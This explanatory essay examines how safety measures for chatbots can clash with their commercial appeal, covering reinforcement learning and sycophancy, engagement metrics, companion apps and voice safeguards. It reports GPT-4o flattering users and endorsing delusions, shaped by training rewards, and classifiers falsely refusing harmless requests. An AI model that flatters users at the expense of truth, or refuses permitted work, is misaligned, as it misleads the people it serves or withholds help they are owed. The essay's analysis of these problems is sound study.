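# Safety measures that conflict with what an AI product sells

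## How chatbots are trained, sold and made safe

In August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, replaced GPT-4o, a model that some users loved, with the newer GPT-5. About a day later it restored GPT-4o for paying customers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI GPT-5 model faces backlash, company brings back legacy models for customers* (2025).

In many AI products, as in GPT-4o, the quality that attracts people is also a source of harm. Such qualities can include a humanlike voice, an agreeable manner, a companion's memory of its user, or a software agent's ability to act without asking. Making such a product safer may therefore make it less appealing. How often that happens depends partly on how developers shape a chatbot's manner, how they earn money from it, and at what points they can intervene.

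### How training shapes a chatbot's manner

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The function takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Developers set the numbers by running the model over an enormous quantity of writing and adjusting them slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. The result is called a "base model". To produce a reply, the software picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A base model can continue a recipe or a legal brief, but it has no consistent manner and may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

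A chatbot's manner comes from a second stage of training, called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The company first trains the base model on example answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity to the company's written rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's character.

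People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so developers usually train a second model, a reward model, to predict what human raters would prefer. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback). The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

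P(raters prefer *y* to *y′*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then reweights the answers that the base model would have given:

new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × e^(β·*r*(*x*, *y*))

The number β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. A large β can turn a slight preference among raters into a much stronger one in the model. Suppose a user says something false, and the base model is equally likely to agree or to correct them. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, it scores about 0.2 higher than the correction. The trained model then agrees 55% of the time if β is 1, and 88% of the time if β is 10.

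Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or of their interests. Shapira and colleagues describe two reasons raters may reward it. An agreeing answer may feel kinder and spare the user embarrassment, or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief. By the same formula, training makes a model more truthful wherever corrections score higher than agreement. If the base model almost never endorses a given falsehood, training has little to amplify.

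Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user for each question, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers then drew several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts as the number of draws grew, and fell on the rest.

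The underlying human judgments look less biased toward agreement than this might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, used an AI grader to compare how agreeable the winning and losing answers were in three collections of human judgments. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply, the winner was more agreeable than the loser 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often tied on agreeableness, and the preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where the user was right and agreeing was correct.

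The evidence that people prefer flattering answers is mixed. On moral and interpersonal claims that a grader classed as invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned 2.3 points the other way. The Chatbot Arena figure is probably more relevant to commercial products, because its voters choose for themselves, much as customers do when they press a thumbs-up button. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to GPT-4o's reward signals in April 2025, and later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that was limiting sycophancy.

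Customers value a chatbot that knows who they are, but this feature can make a model more sycophantic even after its training is finished. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### System prompts, classifiers and system cards

Developers can also steer a model without retraining it, usually through a system prompt, a block of instructions that the company places before the conversation and the user normally does not see. The instructions might be to keep answers short, play a particular character or avoid praising the user. Because the prompt is only text, a company can change it in minutes. When GPT-4o's flattery became obvious in April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night as a stopgap. Restoring the previous version of the model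 took around another 24 hours.

A classifier is a program, often a smaller language model, that sorts text into categories. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses one for market research, sorting messages into 53 categories. A classifier can also be a safety device. When it puts a message in a category such as "possible self-harm", the product can block the message, send it to a different model or show a helpline number. The classifier can miss a dangerous message, or it can cause a false refusal, the rejection of a harmless request. Tuning it to make fewer errors of one kind generally produces more of the other.

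A system card is a public document in which a developer describes the safety tests it ran on a major new model and what they found. It does not change the product, but researchers, journalists and courts can use it to see what the company knew at launch. Its contents depend on what the company tests. OpenAI acknowledged that in April 2025 it had no pre-launch test that tracked sycophancy, although its own rules of behaviour discouraged sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

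### What companies sell and what they count

Companies first sold chatbots by subscription. In August 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month and ChatGPT Pro cost $200, according to VentureBeat. Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, offers basic chat for free and charges $9.99 a month for faster replies and extras such as voice calls, according to the investment-research firm Sacra. OpenAI also sells to businesses and charges software developers by usage.

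Advertising is newer and growing fast. ChatGPT began carrying advertisements in February 2026 and had more than 100,000 advertisers by October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the advertising business at $1 billion a year at the end of August, and described a free, advertising-supported tier that helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion weekly users. By early December the annual pace had reached $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure is extrapolated from the days around Cyber Monday, and the pace before the holidays was $2 billion. OpenAI projects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so advertising is still a small part of its income.

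Smaller apps often rely on in-app purchases for revenue. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, cited an estimate that one companion app, Linky AI, took in $700,000 from them in one month of 2026.

Subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases give sellers different incentives. A subscriber who writes ten messages a month pays as much as one who writes a thousand and costs less to serve, so the seller mainly needs that person not to cancel. With advertising, each extra session is another chance to show an ad. In-app purchases depend on the users who most want more from the chatbot, who may include those most attached to it.

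Companies measure use of their chatbots by daily active users (how many people use the product on a given day), time spent, and retention (the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 and that some researchers did not see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important yardstick. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. He told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.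 When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-4o's return, he said the company would "watch usage" in deciding how long to keep offering older models, according to a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

Retention figures don't distinguish users who return for help with a spreadsheet from users who return because they cannot stop. OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that people come back because ChatGPT is useful, which must often be true. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) asserts that friendliness drives engagement and revenue, as on social media, but offers no measurements. Better evidence comes from OpenAI's own A/B test of the April 2025 update. In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries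 that users preferred the version that turned out to be sycophantic and were more likely to come back to it daily. The update changed several things at once, including memory, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect came from flattery.

### Assistants, companion apps and the people who confide in them

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are meant for almost any task, including personal conversation. A companion app is a chatbot designed for a continuing personal relationship with its user. *AI Companions*, a 2026 guide by Polgar and Ferentinos from the non-profit All Tech Is Human, gives 40 million users for Replika, one of the oldest such apps, and 20 million for Character.AI. English-language companion apps had over 16 million daily and 68 million monthly users, according to Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025). Companion apps sell the relationship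 itself, while for an assistant it is a by-product. Even so, an assistant with a billion weekly users may well have such relationships with more people than all the companion apps combined.

The best recent American figure comes from a May 2026 survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), which found that 27% of US adults who use the internet turn to language models for social, emotional or personal purposes. This broad category includes entertainment as well as romantic chats and company when alone, as Newsday noted, and the share was almost 40% among adults under 50. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports that in a sample of 1,000 such users, 53% say they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, 50% say they talk through personal problems or feelings with it, and 31% say they consider their chatbot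 a friend. The 31% amounts to about 8% of online American adults. More than a third of the sample thought that chatbots agreed with them too much.

Company records give lower numbers than surveys because they count different things. OpenAI told reporters that "self-expression", which covers casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection, made up 9% of ChatGPT messages in June 2026, more than double the share in August 2024. In a study of a million conversations, Anthropic found that about 6% of Claude's users sought personal guidance, mostly on health and careers, and about 12% of that group wanted relationship advice. A survey counts someone who asks for help with a marriage once and with code fifty times as a companion user, even though almost all of that person's messages are about code.

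The habit is more common among young people. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used it as a friend were lonelier on average, but the survey does not show whether loneliness led them to the chatbot or resulted from using it. In a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot (Reuters, *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*). About 51% found it easy to talk to a chatbot about mental health and personal issues, compared with 37% for a psychologist, 61% for parents and 68% for friends.

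### Where a safety measure can act

A mitigation is any measure meant to make a harm rarer or smaller. Developers can apply one at several points between the training of a model and the person using it, and OpenAI has tried all of them on ChatGPT since the spring of 2025:

- Training: GPT-5, the default model from August 2025, validates users less than GPT-4o did and pushes back against delusional thinking.
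- Instructions: the overnight change to the system prompt in April 2025 told the model, in effect, to tone itself down.
- Filters on input or output: in September 2025 ChatGPT began testing a router that passes sensitive or emotional messages to a more careful model, as Turley explained in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced.
- Interface: ChatGPT encourages users to take a break during a long session.
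- Limits on who may use a feature: OpenAI prepared a system to estimate users' ages and apply "age-appropriate settings" to minors, as Gizmodo reported.
- Withdrawal: OpenAI pulled the April 2025 update altogether, days after releasing it.

Where a company intervenes determines which users bear the drawbacks. A break reminder barely changes the product, and users can dismiss it. An age limit doesn't change the product for adults, so vulnerable adults still face its risks. Retraining the model affects every conversation, including those of users who were never in danger. Some of these users told OpenAI that the safer GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

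## What it means for a safety measure to conflict with a product's main value

When OpenAI made ChatGPT less effusive, people who had never been in danger lost something they liked. Their complaints do not prove that safety conflicted with appeal, because OpenAI may have clumsily removed harmless warmth along with the flattery. Distinguishing a real conflict from poor execution requires an exact definition of conflict.

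A product's core feature is the property that is its users' main reason for choosing or paying for it. A core-value conflict occurs when reducing the risk of a core feature also reduces its value, because both come from the same property. For example, a companion app that remembers everything its user confides makes the user feel known, and that feeling may be what makes the app so hard to give up. If so, a version that forgets would be safer but less valuable, and better engineering would not resolve the conflict. If the danger is instead that hackers might read the stored conversations, encryption would reduce the risk without the user noticing. Encryption would then be a separable mitigation, a measure that reduces harm and leaves the core feature's value nearly intact.

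The definition is silent on how bad the harm is and on whether anyone should act. A conflict can be real and trivial.

### Four problems that resemble it

Most safety work takes time or money. An extra month of testing delays a launch, and a second model that checks every reply makes the service slower and more expensive, but the customer ends up with the same product. Seat belts are the usual example. In *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, an early 2026 forum in Issues in Science and Technology, a policy advocate at the children's charity Common Sense Media points out that requiring seat belts did not stop the car industry from succeeding, and expects the same of safeguards for AI. The comparison holds for any safeguard that leaves the product working as before, but people disagree about whether a less affectionate companion would still work as before.

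False refusals are errors. If a programmer asks how to kill a stuck process and a classifier blocks the question because of the word "kill", the programmer loses an answer and nobody becomes safer. A more accurate classifier improves both safety and usefulness. But when a novelist and a poisoner type the same question, no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. The product must then answer both or refuse both, which is much closer to a true conflict.

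Dark patterns are design tricks that increase use without giving users anything they value, such as a chatbot that pleads with people not to log off. Removing one may hurt the company's figures, but users lose nothing they value. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people in relationships with chatbots, lists emotional persuasion and boundary-pushing as dark patterns, but treats anthropomorphism (attributing human traits, such as feelings, to a machine) as both a desirable feature and a source of risk. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, by contrast, calls a chatbot's pretence of friendship a dark pattern in itself. If that were right, a humanlike manner would have no real value to lose, and most of the conflict would disappear. But Luria also observes that most people already know they are talking to a machine. People who know this and still want the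 warmth are getting something they chose.

Ordinary misuse of a neutral tool is also different, because the tool's features contribute almost nothing to the harm. A blackmailer can write letters in a word processor, but removing the spell-checker would not prevent any blackmail. A feature stops being neutral once it makes the harm much easier than other available tools do.

### The argument and its weak points

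The case for saying that a product faces a core-value conflict has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The feature causes the harm.
2. The feature is what users value.
3. No design separates the harm from the value.
4. Therefore someone must choose how much value to give up for how much safety.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the disagreements are about whether the premises are true. The conclusion doesn't imply a ban, and it leaves open whether the user, the company or the legislature should choose.

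Much of the evidence that humanlike chatbots cause harm is indirect. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured how human a text sounds by using GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate how much more probable the text is after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". In chatbot replies, this score correlated strongly with a similar score for social closeness (0.87) and less strongly with one for warmth (0.45). Other researchers have linked closeness and warmth to overreliance and emotional dependence, meaning attachment strong enough to harm a person's wellbeing, relationships or ability to stop. But Cheng and colleagues scored text and did not observe harm to users.

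The best objection is therefore that something else causes the harm. Lonely people may seek out warm chatbots and also fare badly for reasons unrelated to the warmth. Or the harm may come from a property that tends to accompany warmth, such as endorsing delusions, which is dangerous in a flat tone too. Two papers offer some evidence against this objection. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which followed users over time, reports that continued use deepened reliance and dependence as well as engagement. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) concludes that anthropomorphism increases trust and also fosters misplaced trust, as one would expect if a single property had both effects. Neither finding rules out the objection as firmly as an experiment that randomly assigns users to versions of a chatbot differing only in the feature being tested.

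Users may value human-sounding AI less than the number who protested GPT-4o's disappearance suggests. Cheng and colleagues found that preferred answers sounded slightly less human than rejected ones across more than 400,000 examples from five collections of judgments, four made by people and one by an AI model. The gap was largest, at 4%, in a collection with many questions about contested values. Preferred answers sounded more human only for greetings, and that difference was not statistically significant.

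This is the best objection to the second premise, but the comparison does not hold the quality of the answers constant. In one of the published examples, a user asks how to make some code run asynchronously. The rejected answer cheerfully offers to help, while the preferred one lists ways to do it. A reader could choose the second for its content, regardless of tone. The data also come from general-purpose chatbots, and the researchers note that people seeking emotional support favour more empathetic language.

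Other studies find that people differ in whether they like humanlike chatbots. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), participants edited chatbot text to make it less humanlike. Some said that humanlike text "feels more friendly and relatable", while others found it "creepy and less helpful". In *CompanionSim* (2026), outside raters read artificially generated conversations, and they liked and trusted a chatbot less when it behaved like a companion. But they might have liked it more if they had been in the conversation themselves. These studies make it doubtful that a humanlike manner is the core feature of a general assistant, but they provide little evidence about people who signed up for a companion.

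The claim that no design can separate harm from value is the hardest to establish because it covers every possible design. Luria objects that all chatbots could be less humanlike "without necessarily compromising function and benefit". For example, a companion chatbot can offer emotional support without saying "I also feel that way sometimes."

Cheng and colleagues tested a similar idea. They retrained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on 500 pairs of answers in which the preferred one also sounded less human. The retrained model sounded less human and scored higher overall on a standard benchmark, improving in reasoning and safety but getting worse in ordinary chat. When raters compared the two versions on 500 prompts, they preferred the retrained model 40% of the time and the original 36%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. For factual work, then, a less humanlike tone seems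 to do little harm. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the chat score fell because the benchmark gives humanlike answers too much credit, but people may also want such answers in conversation. Raters who chose the original called it "friendly" and "personable".

Other designs aim to limit when a chatbot acts as a friend, or where the friendship leads:

- In the Issues in Science and Technology forum, a contribution co-written by the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposes that minors choose a role for the chatbot, such as tutor or companion, at the start of each conversation. The role would then stay fixed, much as the user of a Swiss Army knife has to pick a blade or a corkscrew. This would keep a maths tutor from drifting into being a confidant. It would do nothing about the risks of a companion that the user had deliberately selected, although the authors would disable that role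 below a certain age.
- *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) proposes software that estimates where a user's relationship with the chatbot is heading, and picks the reply that keeps the most safe and useful continuations open. If it worked, it could leave a warm manner in place for most people and adjust it only where dependence was growing.

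In the same forum, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, takes the opposite view, arguing that the technical properties of some systems and the incentives behind them make certain uses "inherently dangerous", and that only prohibition would reliably protect minors. Nobody has shown this. Evidence can establish at most that no design tried so far separates the harm from the value, and a better design could still do so.

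### An invented example with numbers

The following example and its numbers are invented. Let *s* be the intensity of a feature that a designer can adjust, such as how affectionate an AI companion is, from 0 (absent) to 1 (full strength). *Humanizing Machines* (2025) similarly advises designers to measure how strong a chatbot's humanlike cues are and to match them to the task.

Suppose that the feature gives users a value of 10*s* and does harm of 8*s*². Value then grows steadily, while harm starts small and accelerates. The net value is

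10*s* − 8*s*²

Increasing the feature's intensity *s* adds value at a rate of 10 and harm at a rate of 16*s*. These are equal at *s* = 10/16 = 0.625, where the net value peaks at 3.125. Full intensity gives a net value of 2, and removing the feature gives 0. In this example, a moderate version is better than either the unrestricted product or a ban.

| Intensity *s* | Value | Harm | Net value | Firm's net | Net value if a mitigation halves the harm |
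|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 0.625 | 6.25 | 3.125 | 3.125 | 5.47 | 4.69 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Suppose the firm can charge customers for the feature's full value but bears only a quarter of the harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation. Its net gain is 10*s* − 2*s*², which rises until *s* = 1, so it sells the feature at full strength. It would do the same if it bore half the harm. The firm weakens the feature only when it bears more than 62.5% of the harm, so moderate penalties may have no effect on the design.

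Now suppose a separable mitigation halves the harm at every setting. The net value becomes 10*s* − 4*s*², which is highest at full intensity, where it equals 6. The conflict is gone because the firm's choice is now also the best choice for society. The people harmed may still prefer a lower intensity without the mitigation. Total harm is now 4, half of what the unrestricted product caused, but reducing the intensity to 0.625 instead would have left only 3.125.

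A moderate setting is best only if the last increases in intensity do disproportionate harm. If harm rose in a straight line, the best setting would be at one extreme: full intensity if harm were 8*s*, or zero if it were 12*s*.

An average also doesn't show how harm is distributed. A harm of 8 per user could mean that everyone loses 8, or that one user in a hundred loses 800 and the rest lose nothing. In the second case, setting the dial to 0.625 takes 3.75 from each of the other 99 to protect that one person. A measure aimed at the people in danger would be far better, if the company could find them. Some victims are not users at all, such as someone whose voice a fraudster clones. That person gets none of the value, and subtracting their loss from the customers' enjoyment assumes that the enjoyment can make up for the loss.

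In practice, no one knows the numbers either. The 8 might really be 4, in which case full intensity yields a gain of 6 and half intensity a gain of 4. Or it might be 16, in which case full intensity yields a loss of 6 and half intensity a gain of 1. This uncertainty is a reason for caution that the simple calculation leaves out.

### A kitchen knife, a fast car and a cigarette

A kitchen knife's core feature is its sharp edge, which can also cut the user's fingers. Blunting the edge would make the knife safer but less useful, so it fits the definition. Much of the danger can be removed while keeping the edge sharp. A sheath prevents accidents in the drawer, and a rounded tip makes stabbing harder without affecting chopping. Hardly anyone wants to resolve the conflict that remains, because most cuts are small and the person holding the knife understands the risk.

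Whether a speed limiter conflicts with a car's main value depends on what the buyer wanted. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so the danger rises faster than the speed does, much as in the invented example. A device that stops a car from going above 130 kilometres an hour takes away almost nothing that the buyer of a family car paid for, but much of what the buyer of a sports car paid for. Only the sports car has a core-value conflict, even though the device and the risk to pedestrians are the same in both cars.

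Cigarettes are a harder case, which researchers have studied in randomised trials. *Comparison between Gradual Reduced Nicotine Content and Usual Nicotine Content Groups* explains that nicotine causes the addiction, while other chemicals in tobacco and smoke cause the diseases. A cigarette with very little nicotine therefore still produces toxic smoke, and it protects smokers mainly by making them want fewer cigarettes.

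In *Randomized Trial of Reduced-Nicotine Standards for Cigarettes*, Donny, Denlinger and colleagues (2015) gave free cigarettes to 840 American smokers who had no current interest in quitting. Some smoked their usual brand, and the rest smoked specially made cigarettes without knowing how much nicotine they contained. After six weeks, people given cigarettes with a normal nicotine level, 15.8 milligrams per gram of tobacco, were smoking 21.3 a day, while those given the lowest level, 0.4 milligrams, were smoking 14.9. The low-nicotine cigarettes were also less appealing. People given 2.4 milligrams or less predicted they would smoke fewer than 11 a day at $6 a pack, compared with 17 for those given the normal level.

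A modest cut in nicotine, to 5.2 milligrams or a third of the normal dose, achieved little. Smokers still smoked 20.8 cigarettes a day. A company that slightly limits a feature may likewise lose some of the feature's value without making the product any safer.

The drop in smoking at lower doses may also be smaller than it looks. Between 73 and 81% of participants on reduced nicotine admitted to smoking other cigarettes during the study, compared with 57% of those on the normal dose, and carbon monoxide in their breath did not fall significantly. *Underreporting of non-study cigarette use by study participants*, a later reanalysis, estimated that participants did not report 85 to 91% of the outside cigarettes they smoked in the sixth week. This is displacement, in which users switch to another product and the risk continues there.

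*Effect of immediate vs gradual reduction in nicotine content of cigarettes* (2018) reports a clearer health benefit in a larger trial of 1,250 smokers over 20 weeks. Cutting nicotine immediately to 0.4 milligrams lowered carbon monoxide and two other markers of exposure to toxic smoke. Cutting it in monthly steps made no significant difference over the whole period, although those smokers spent much of it on higher doses.

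*Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025), a proposed rule from the US Food and Drug Administration, would limit nicotine to 0.7 milligrams per gram to make cigarettes less addictive. Cigarette makers regard such a cut as the end of the product. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden’s Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut*, the companies replied that the limit is effectively zero, which the law forbids the agency to require.

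If a cigarette is a way of getting nicotine, removing most of the nicotine conflicts with the product's main value. But smokers can get nicotine without smoke. Higgins, Sigmon and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced Nicotine Cigarettes and E-Cigarettes in High-Risk Populations*, studied 326 smokers with psychiatric conditions or little formal education. After 16 weeks, those with normal cigarettes smoked 22.5 a day, those with very-low-nicotine cigarettes smoked 14.3, and those who also had e-cigarettes in flavours they had picked smoked 7.6. Only this last group had significantly lower levels of carbon monoxide and a marker of a tobacco carcinogen than the group with normal cigarettes.

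So a product can largely separate nicotine from lung disease, but not from addiction. Even separating it from lung disease has a drawback, because over half of the flavours that participants picked were fruity or sweet, and the FDA had restricted such flavours over concern that they draw young people to e-cigarettes.

Addiction also makes it harder to tell what counts as value. No one in the 2015 trial planned to quit when they joined, yet a month after it ended, 34.7% of the group on the lowest nicotine dose said they had tried to, compared with 17% of the group on the normal dose. Some of what those smokers had been paying for was probably relief from a craving that cigarettes had caused. To that extent, nicotine works like a dark pattern, and removing it takes away little of value. Similarly, a heavy user's wish to keep a chatbot exactly as it is may be poor evidence of its value to them.

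### How to decide a given case

Four questions, asked about one feature, one harm and one group of users, settle most cases:

1. Does the harm fall when the developer turns down this feature and changes nothing else? If it doesn't, the cause lies elsewhere.
2. Do users lose something that they would choose to keep, knowing the risk and thinking about it at a calm moment? Time spent in the app cannot answer this, because dark patterns raise it too. Better evidence is what people pay for, what they choose when both versions are available, and whether they still miss the feature a month later.
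3. How much harm remains after the best separable measures? American courts ask a related question about safer designs. A company that has not tried such measures cannot claim that none work.
4. Does reducing the remaining harm further take away value that users would choose to keep? If it does, the conflict is real, but it covers only that remaining harm.

The second question is probably enough to settle the case of a humanlike tone in a coding assistant, since the evidence from Cheng and colleagues suggests that most programmers would lose little without the pleasantries. But a companion that never claims to feel anything may be a different product to someone who pays for a simulated partner. The answer to the second question is plainly yes in that case, so the decision depends on whether the affection itself causes the harm and whether anyone can build a version that keeps the affection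 without fostering dependence.

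## Humanlike voice

Unlike text, speech always has a pitch, a pace and an accent, and listeners use these to form an impression of the speaker. A company that sells a talking assistant therefore has to decide how human the assistant should sound. Since 2023, OpenAI has made each generation of ChatGPT's voice feature more lifelike than the last.

### How software came to sound like a person

ChatGPT's first voice feature, released in September 2023, chained three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. "I'm fine" produces the same transcript whether the user says it cheerfully or in tears, so the language model could not react to the difference. Each handoff also added a delay. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) calls the resulting replies "slow and stilted".

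GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is a speech-to-speech model, in which a single neural network takes in sound and produces sound. It can therefore respond to the user's tone and vary its own. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model could answer in as little as 232 milliseconds and took 320 on average, about as long as a person takes in conversation. But Advanced Voice Mode, the product built on it, still worked in turns. It treated silence as a sign that the user had finished, so it could interrupt anyone who paused to think.

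GPT-Live, which replaced it as the default in July 2026, is "full-duplex", meaning it listens while it speaks. Many times a second it chooses whether to talk, wait, stop or interrupt, and it can say "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user is still talking. If a question needs a web search or harder reasoning, it passes the question to a second model and keeps the conversation going until the answer comes back.

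Customers have practical reasons to want humanlike voice features. Quick replies make a service easier to use, because two seconds of silence on a phone call make people wonder whether the line has dropped. They also give the software the timing of an attentive listener. Better handling of pauses helps people who are searching for a word. In OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026), the language-tutoring company Speak reports that the new model interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier systems. That restraint would be a sign of patience in a human tutor, and learners may well hear it that way.

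A murmured "mhmm" shows users that the software is still following them. A soft click could do this without implying that anyone is interested. Laughter, audible breaths and hesitation give a stronger false impression of a person, because software doesn't breathe and has no reason to be amused or embarrassed. Sellers value these sounds because speech without them seems mechanical. An "um" can also fill the pause before a reply.

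Intonation is the hardest cue to do without. It shows which word matters and whether a sentence is a question, and it makes bedtime stories, which OpenAI advertises as a use, worth listening to. But according to *Disclosure By Design* (2026), listeners automatically treat intonation, accent and emotional inflection as signals of identity and social intent. Speech therefore gives a stronger impression of personhood than text, even to people who know the voice is artificial. If so, a law requiring companies to tell users they are talking to a machine will not remove that impression.

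How much users would lose with a plainer voice depends on why they are talking. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week speak to ChatGPT, but that figure includes people who only dictate text. Someone who asks for a recipe with wet hands mainly wants to avoid typing, so a flat voice would do, while someone practising spoken French wants a convincing partner. In OpenAI's own head-to-head comparisons, people who held matched five-to-ten-minute conversations strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode. GPT-Live has smoother turn-taking and fewer interruptions as well as a more expressive voice, so the result doesn't show how much people value the humanlike sound on its own.

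### Imitation and emotional reliance in the GPT-4o system card

OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, after more than 100 outside testers had spent almost four months probing the model for risks. In rare cases during testing, the model accidentally imitated the user's voice. This is probably because it generates sound by predicting what comes next, and in many recordings a person's voice is followed by more of the same voice. The ability could also help a fraudster impersonate someone.

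To address this, OpenAI hired actors to record a small set of approved voices and trained the model on example replies in those voices. It then built a separate classifier that compares the model's speech with the chosen voice in real time and ends the conversation if they don't match.

In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, both in English and in other languages (a recall of 1.0). About one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages (a precision of 0.96 and 0.95). The share of false alarms is probably higher in everyday use, because real deviations are rare there, while the tests deliberately included other voices. OpenAI acknowledged that the check was disconnecting some non-English conversations unnecessarily.

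Apart from those dropped conversations, users lose almost nothing when ChatGPT is limited to preset voices and monitored by a classifier, because they wanted it to talk but hardly any wanted it to use their own voice. This safeguard is a clear example of a separable mitigation.

Some other audio safeguards removed part of the product. To avoid infringing copyright, OpenAI instructed an early test version of Advanced Voice Mode not to sing at all. It also restricted erotic and violent speech, reasoning that it might be more evocative or harmful aloud than in writing.

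The system card contains observations about emotional reliance and a plan to learn more. Some testers spoke to the model as though they had a bond with it, for example by saying "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked benign but wanted to know what might happen over longer periods. It suggested that users might come to need less human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It also noticed that the model lets users interrupt at any time, which would be rude between people, and wondered whether long use might change social norms.

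OpenAI could fix the problem of unapproved voices because a program can compare a moment of audio with an approved voice and get a clear answer. It could only study users' dependence, since no recording of a friendly sentence shows whether it will make a listener more dependent. The same sentence may comfort one listener and help persuade another to stay at home for the evening, and the effect may take months to appear.

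A company could still make the voice flatter for everyone, but that would take away the natural conversation it set out to sell. OpenAI came close to describing a core-value conflict when it discussed a model that completes tasks and remembers personal details. It wrote that these abilities create "both a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence". But in 2024 OpenAI had only a plausible suspicion that a humanlike voice causes dependence, so the lack of a fix might have been due to a real conflict or to ignorance about the cause.

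### "Sky" and the trade in cloned voices

Preset voices prevent imitation only if they don't imitate anyone themselves. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o with a voice called Sky. Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*, said she had turned down Sam Altman's September 2023 offer to voice ChatGPT. She said Sky sounded so much like her that close friends could not tell the difference. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said it was a different actress's natural voice.

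OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* dates the start of casting to May 2023, several months before the offer that Johansson described. That timing is some evidence against deliberate copying, although it can't show why the company liked the voice it chose. The output classifier didn't help, because it checks whether speech matches an approved voice, and Sky was one. Withdrawing Sky left ChatGPT with four other voices and the same abilities, so OpenAI could resolve the dispute without making its product less humanlike.

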